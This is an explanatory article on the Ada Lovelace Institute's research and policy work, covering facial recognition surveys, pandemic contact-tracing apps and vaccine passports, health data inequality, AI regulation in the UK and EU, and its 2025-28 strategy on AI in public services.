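The Ada Lovelace Institute's founding aims were to bring different voices together, build evidence and promote trustworthy practices. Its *Strategy 2025-28* keeps the first two almost unchanged but changes the third to "influencing policy and practice". The founders had planned codes of behaviour for new technologies, but within a few years the institute was asking Parliament and the European Union for laws. By 2026, much of its research concerned AI in schools, councils and other public services.

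### Facial recognition

Facial recognition software measures the features of a face and compares them with stored images. By 2019, police trials in London and Wales had led to protests and a court case, and the owners of land around King's Cross station had been using the technology on passers-by. For *Beyond face value* (2019), the Ada Lovelace Institute commissioned YouGov to survey public opinion online. Between 12 and 16 July, 4,109 people aged 16 and over read a short definition and chose which possible uses they would permit with appropriate safeguards.

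| Use | Would permit it |
|---|---|
| Police, in criminal investigations | 70% |
| Unlocking a smartphone | 54% |
| Replacing passports at airports | 50% |
| Police, in day-to-day policing | 49% |
| Tracking shoppers in supermarkets | 7% |
| Monitoring pupils' expressions and behaviour | 6% |
| Assessing the personality and mood of job candidates | 4% |

Nine in ten respondents had heard of facial recognition, but only 53% said they knew anything about it and 5% said they knew a lot. The survey therefore recorded first reactions, and the institute wanted public consultation to follow.

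It also wanted companies to stop selling the technology in the meantime. Half of respondents agreed that companies should not sell it to the police for now, and 70% said the same about schools. The institute had already called for a pause before it published these figures, as had the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. Support for a pause in police use was not strong. The survey found that 65% opposed a government ban on police use, and 71% thought the police should be able to use facial recognition in public spaces if it helped reduce crime, though 55% wanted the government to limit police use to specific circumstances.

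Both sides of the debate have since simplified the results. The Nuffield Foundation's *British public want restrictions on the use of facial recognition technology* described 67% of people as opposed to the technology's use in schools, but the survey had measured discomfort, counting anyone who scored their comfort at five or less out of ten. A government publication, *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology*, cites the 70% figure as a sign of high public support for police use, but its summary leaves out the institute's main point, the condition about safeguards.

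Facial recognition is typically less accurate for people of colour, who therefore had most reason to worry about it, but only 236 of the survey's respondents, or 6%, came from ethnic minorities. Of those 236, 56% wanted a right to consent or opt out, compared with 46% of the whole sample. The institute acknowledged that these groups were under-represented and said more research was needed.

The survey opened a three-year programme of public engagement and legal research. In an article for Interface, the institute argued that greater accuracy alone would not make facial recognition acceptable, because a shop could still put people of colour on its watchlist more often than others. The legal research ended in 2022 with an independent review by the barrister Matthew Ryder. He recommended a new law on biometric data (data about people's bodies and behaviour) and a suspension of live facial recognition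 until there was a binding code. The institute had already suggested in 2019 that the government use a pause in sales to develop legislation, so the review made an existing position more specific.

The Metropolitan Police reported in July 2025 that live facial recognition had helped it make more than 1,000 arrests since the start of 2024. Those arrests are a serious argument against suspending its use, but they do not settle which rules should apply. The institute returned to the subject that year and found that the UK's fragmented rules gave neither legal certainty nor adequate protection. According to the Nuffield Foundation, the Home Office cited this work in a consultation on police use of biometrics.

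### Contact tracing and vaccine passports

The pandemic forced the institute to work much faster. In April 2020, a few weeks into the first lockdown, it published *Exit through the App Store?*, a rapid review of the evidence on technologies that might help end the restrictions. These included contact-tracing apps, which use a phone's Bluetooth signal to record who has been near whom and warn people exposed to the virus. The institute concluded that the evidence did not yet justify launching such an app nationally, and called for independent oversight and new laws to control how the data was used.

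The government went ahead without such a law. It abandoned its first design, which would have collected data centrally, and in September 2020 launched an app in England and Wales that kept most of the data on users' phones. The app was more useful than the institute's review had suggested. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) estimated that it had prevented 284,000 infections by the end of that December by one method and 594,000 by another. The institute had judged the evidence available in April, before anyone had a working app to study. Even so, a country that had waited for strong evidence would have lost some of that benefit.

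Vaccine passports raised a similar problem in 2021. The institute convened experts under Sir Jonathan Montgomery, a health lawyer who had chaired the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. In February, they advised that a passport scheme was not yet justified, because vaccination status did not clearly show whether a person could infect others. In May, the institute published *Checkpoints for vaccine passports*, which set out what any scheme would need, including scientific evidence of a public health benefit, a specific purpose, clear law and public legitimacy.

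This advice treated passports mainly as a way to control infection, but they could also persuade people to get vaccinated. Mills and Rüttenauer (2021) compared six countries in *The effect of mandatory COVID-19 certificates on vaccine uptake* and found that certificates raised uptake in France, Israel, Italy and Switzerland, where it had been relatively low, but not in Germany or Denmark. A government that cared most about vaccination rates could reasonably have reached a different conclusion from the institute's, though the objections about fairness and privacy would still have applied.

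The Ada Lovelace Institute claims in its strategy to have influenced the adoption and design of both technologies, but it doesn't identify a decision that changed as a result. Privacy campaigners, academics and MPs were making many of the same arguments at the time, so the institute's contribution is hard to separate from theirs.

### Health data and inequality

The institute and Understanding Patient Data had studied what would make the use of health data in NHS data partnerships fair. In its next health programme, the institute worked with the Health Foundation to examine who might lose out when health services came to depend on such data. For *The data divide* (2021), the partners surveyed the British public about health technologies that had spread during the pandemic. The title refers to the gap between people who can use and benefit from these technologies and people who cannot. The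 partners found that this gap often followed existing disadvantages such as low income and disability.

*A knotted pipeline* (2022) traced data through a health system to find where inequality arises. Staff may record some groups' details badly, developers may build tools on those records, and services may then rely on the results. A fault introduced at one stage is hard to correct at the next. *Access denied?* (2023) examined the obstacles that digital health services create for people on low incomes.

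Through this work the institute paid more attention to the services around a technology. An accurate symptom checker is little help to a patient who cannot afford mobile data, and a lawful system can still direct care away from people whose records are incomplete. The 2025 strategy calls AI "sociotechnical", meaning that the technology and its social setting shape each other, and the institute lists this among the main lessons of its first seven years.

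### The turn to AI law

In *Regulate to innovate* (2021), the institute argued that the UK needed clear rules if people were to benefit from AI. It wrote the report to influence a government white paper, which appeared in March 2023. Ministers decided against a new law or regulator and asked existing regulators to apply general principles. That July the institute responded with *Regulating AI in the UK*, which pointed to gaps in regulators' coverage and resources. According to GRIP's *New report questions credibility of UK approach to AI regulation*, the institute thought the government's approach could undermine its own ambition to make Britain an "AI superpower".

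The European Union had chosen legislation. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with stricter duties for riskier uses of AI. In March 2022 the institute published an assessment by Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law, together with 18 recommendations of its own. Edwards identified several weaknesses in the draft:

- It regulated AI like an ordinary product, although many companies may build, adapt and use one system in turn. She wanted duties for the developers of general-purpose models, which other companies build into their own products.
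- It gave almost no rights to the people whom AI systems affect, so she proposed a way for them to complain.
- It sorted uses into risk categories without clear criteria for doing so.
- It did not require anyone to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

The final Act, which came into force in August 2024, partly meets three of these points. It gives developers of general-purpose models duties of their own, lets people complain to a national authority, and requires public bodies and some companies to assess how certain high-risk systems affect fundamental rights.

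The institute counts the Act among the laws it has influenced, but this resemblance is weak evidence for the claim. More than 100 civil society organisations had asked for rights assessments and a means of redress in November 2021, four months before the institute's paper. EU governments were already discussing general-purpose AI by then, and the release of ChatGPT a year later made the subject impossible to avoid. The institute was probably one of many groups involved, and a useful one. A stronger claim would need a lawmaker or official to credit its work, or an amendment that clearly came from it, and the strategy gives no example of either.

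According to the Nuffield Foundation, the institute helped to develop an amendment to the Data (Use and Access) Bill in 2025. The bill gave scientific research some freedom from data protection rules, and the institute feared that large technology companies would describe their own product development as research. The foundation says the amendment led to a clarification of the definition in Parliament, and that the Information Commissioner's Office promised early guidance to limit misuse.

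Critics of the European approach include Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. He argued in *The future of European competitiveness* (2024) that the EU's many digital laws held back innovation, and he included the AI Act among his concerns. The institute counters that governments have been too willing to give up existing protections for economic gains that nobody has yet demonstrated. The disagreement is partly about evidence. Draghi could point to Europe's lack of large technology companies, but many things besides regulation help to explain it. The harms that the institute wants to prevent are often hard to count.

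General-purpose models also led the institute to examine how companies test AI. Two common methods are benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and red teaming, where testers try to make a model misbehave. The institute found that developers could game both, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. Andrew Strait, then an associate director, accepted that the tests were useful but advised policymakers against "basing policy decisions on them alone".

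### The 2025 to 2028 strategy

By September 2025, when the institute published its current strategy, governments were losing their enthusiasm for regulation. Its director, Gaia Marcus, wrote of "deregulatory headwinds worldwide" and of how closely the interests of the largest economies had come to match those of powerful technology companies. The strategy has four objectives:

1. Explore how AI affects people, and what "AI in the public interest" could mean to different communities.
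2. Provide evidence on AI where it affects people most, especially in the public sector, and influence how it is used there.
3. Evaluate the incentives that companies and others have to manage the risks of AI.
4. Examine ways to redistribute power and opportunity across society.

The first objective responds to the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint that politicians and companies often say AI serves the public interest without explaining what they mean or asking the public. The institute plans to find out what people want from AI and which uses they would rule out. For its second objective, it argues that public services rely too heavily on companies' own accounts of their products because few independent evaluations exist. It gives priority to health and care, education, justice and welfare.

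The third objective rests on the principle that whoever is best placed to manage a risk should have the incentive and the power to do so. This is often the developer of a model rather than the school or council that uses it. The fourth objective, the most political, is to develop proposals for spreading power over AI more widely, since a few companies control most of the data, computing power and expertise behind it. The institute calls itself a "measured and balanced voice", but a reader who thinks large companies are better at building AI will not regard redistribution as a neutral goal.

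People who worry most about very advanced AI could also criticise the strategy. It lists the belief that AI threatens human existence among several narratives that will each prove incomplete, and none of its four objectives specifically addresses losing control of such systems. Public debate has since moved towards these concerns, and Breese (2026), in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, reported growing pressure on the government to legislate for the most capable models. The institute's agenda partly overlaps with these concerns, since it plans to study AI agents and disruption to the labour market.

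### Public services in 2025 and 2026

The institute's recent publications mostly follow the second objective. The earlier *AI in the public sector* sorted the usual promises about AI in government into two groups, savings of time or money and better services. In 2025, *Learn fast and build things* drew together lessons from more than 30 of the institute's reports. Say noted in *Ada Lovelace Institute highlights issues for AI in public services* that the institute did not present these lessons as comprehensive, but that the same problems had recurred across its case studies. The institute asked for more transparency, proper evaluation, public involvement in design and closer scrutiny of private suppliers.

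The institute's work on schools is one example. *A learning curve?*, a 2025 review by the institute and the Nuffield Foundation, covered AI tools for personalised learning, lesson planning and marking. It found that most teachers who used AI did so informally and that few products had been properly tested. The two organisations followed it in 2026 with *Navigating the future*, on careers advice for young people. They thought AI could make personalised information easier to obtain but might also widen inequality and put privacy at risk, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Report calls for better evidence on the use of AI*.

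The institute's most detailed recent study is about social work. Social workers spend only about 20% of their week face to face with the people they support, partly because they have so many records to write. Councils have therefore been quick to adopt AI tools that transcribe and summarise meetings, and 85 local authorities were using one such product in 2025. According to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on social care law, researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn that year.

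The interviewees were overwhelmingly enthusiastic. Imogen Parker (2026), an associate director at the institute who helped create it while working for the Nuffield Foundation, wrote in *Scribe and prejudice?* that many felt the tools gave them more time for the people in their care. She also described serious errors, including summaries that falsely reported suicidal thoughts. Social workers are fully responsible for what goes into the record, but some spent a few minutes checking it and others spent hours. She thought they might find a subtle gender bias harder to notice than a plain mistake.

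Parker proposed a national What Works Centre to test and compare the tools. She also conceded the strongest point against too much caution, which is that a tired social worker makes mistakes too, and the AI's notes may be just as good or better. The interviews could not settle this because the researchers did not compare the two kinds of notes. The sample was also too small to show how often the errors occur.

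The institute then examined the larger financial claims, such as the government's estimate that AI and other digital technology could save the public sector up to £45 billion a year. *Measuring up* (Parker, 2026), published in May, looked at how researchers arrive at such figures but did not produce its own. Its examples include surveys that ask workers how much time AI has saved them without letting them answer that they lost time. Other studies use AI to judge which tasks AI could do. Few count the cost of a system over its whole life or follow a pilot for long enough to see whether the gains last.

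Companies that sell AI also shape much of the research. The institute recommended that studies report a range of results and measure errors and service quality as well as time (Markson, 2026, *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*). These standards are reasonable, but meeting them takes time, and AI systems now improve so quickly that a careful study may describe a product that councils have already replaced.

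### Public opinion and the missing law

Throughout this period the institute has used surveys to argue for regulation. In a national survey it published with the Alan Turing Institute in 2025, 72% of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. A poll that December found that 89% supported an independent regulator, while only 44% trusted technology companies, according to *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025). Majorities this large are hard to dismiss, but the 89% figure does not show how many people would still want a regulator if it delayed a useful product or raised taxes.

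Parliament has moved closer to the institute's position. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights described the law as "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), and complained that no single body coordinates AI regulation. The committee wanted responsibility to lie with those best able to prevent harm, which is almost the same principle that underlies the institute's third objective.

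Ministers have not been persuaded. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence and that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there, Breese reported. This argument about what companies can build in Britain does not address the institute's concern about the social workers and teachers who already use AI, often through models developed abroad.
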